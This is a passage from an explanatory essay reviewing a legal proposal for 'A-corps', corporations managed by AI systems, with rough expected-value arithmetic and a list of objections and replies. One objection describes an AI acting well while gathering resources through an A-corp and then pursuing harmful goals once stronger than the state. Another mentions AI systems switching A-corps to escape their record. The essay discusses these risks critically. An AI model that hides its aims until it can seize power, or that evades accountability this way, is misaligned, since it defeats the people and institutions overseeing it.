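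We can put rough numbers on this choice. Suppose the A-corp has assets worth 100, and the manager believes with probability p that a new system shares its goals. With the master key, a system with matching goals would double the assets and one with other goals would spend them all. The expected result is 200p, so sharing the key pays only if p is above 0.5. A limited token might bring a gain of 20 or a loss of 10, for an expected gain of

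20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10,

which is positive if p is above one third. A system that the manager doesn't trust with the key may still get a small job.

Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen instance research taxi prices and give it more permissions later. Managers will sometimes misjudge such cases, but A-corps whose managers often do so should run out of money and disappear. Over time, most surviving A-corps should have managers that pursue compatible goals, even if nobody outside knows what the goals are or how many instances are involved.

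This is an ingenious way to avoid reading goals from weights, but as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, an AI has to learn of a penalty before it can respond to it. If the two assistants formed an A-corp and a court fined it for the broken calendar, assistant 1 would go on writing guesses in its notes unless its harness, instructions or further training reflected the fine. Dissolving the A-corp also wouldn't remove a bad habit that came from the shared model's weights.

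### Objections to the A-corp

**AI systems don't fear punishment.** Penalties work on people partly because they cause fear and pain, so critics may say that penalizing software treats it as if it had feelings. Arbel and colleagues reply that only behavior matters, as in their definition of an agent, so punishment can work if the system changes its plans when the penalties change. This answers that objection, but whether AI systems respond reliably to legal penalties is still an empirical question.

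**An A-corp could help a dangerous AI gain power.** The AI might behave well while it collected resources through the A-corp, then pursue harmful goals once it was powerful enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that the resources would be visible, so a court could confiscate them. They also argue that an AI that can earn money legally has less to gain by breaking the law, and that other A-corps would have a reason to help defend the legal order. But confiscation works only while the state is stronger than the AI, and the objection is about what happens once it isn't. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that A-corps would solve this problem on their own.

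**A-corps could come to own much of the economy.** Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to someone anyway, quite possibly a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could limit their size or exclude them from critical industries. This assumes voters and governments would keep enough power to do so, which people worried about humans losing control may doubt.

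**They could be useful to criminals.** Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms for this reason, and he also worries that such businesses would move to countries with weak rules. Arbel and colleagues think that governments could make registration a condition of access to US markets and computing power. They doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, since a pedestrian can't check the registration of the vehicle that hits her, and buyers of illegal goods may prefer an anonymous seller. They would eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI systems that take significant actions in public.

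The human owner could withdraw all the profits, leaving the AI managers with little to protect. Arbel and colleagues concede this, but suggest that owners may find it worthwhile to let successful managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

Arbel and colleagues also name two problems but don't directly answer them: a system that abandons one A-corp for another to escape its record, and a single disaster too large for any A-corp to pay for. The cost of registering and funding a new A-corp would discourage some switching, but it wouldn't help with the disaster, because an A-corp with $1 million has no more to lose by causing $50 million of damage than by causing $1 million. They are open to making owners liable without limit if experience shows this is necessary. That would give the owners more reason to be careful, but the AI managers could still lose only what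 the A-corp held.
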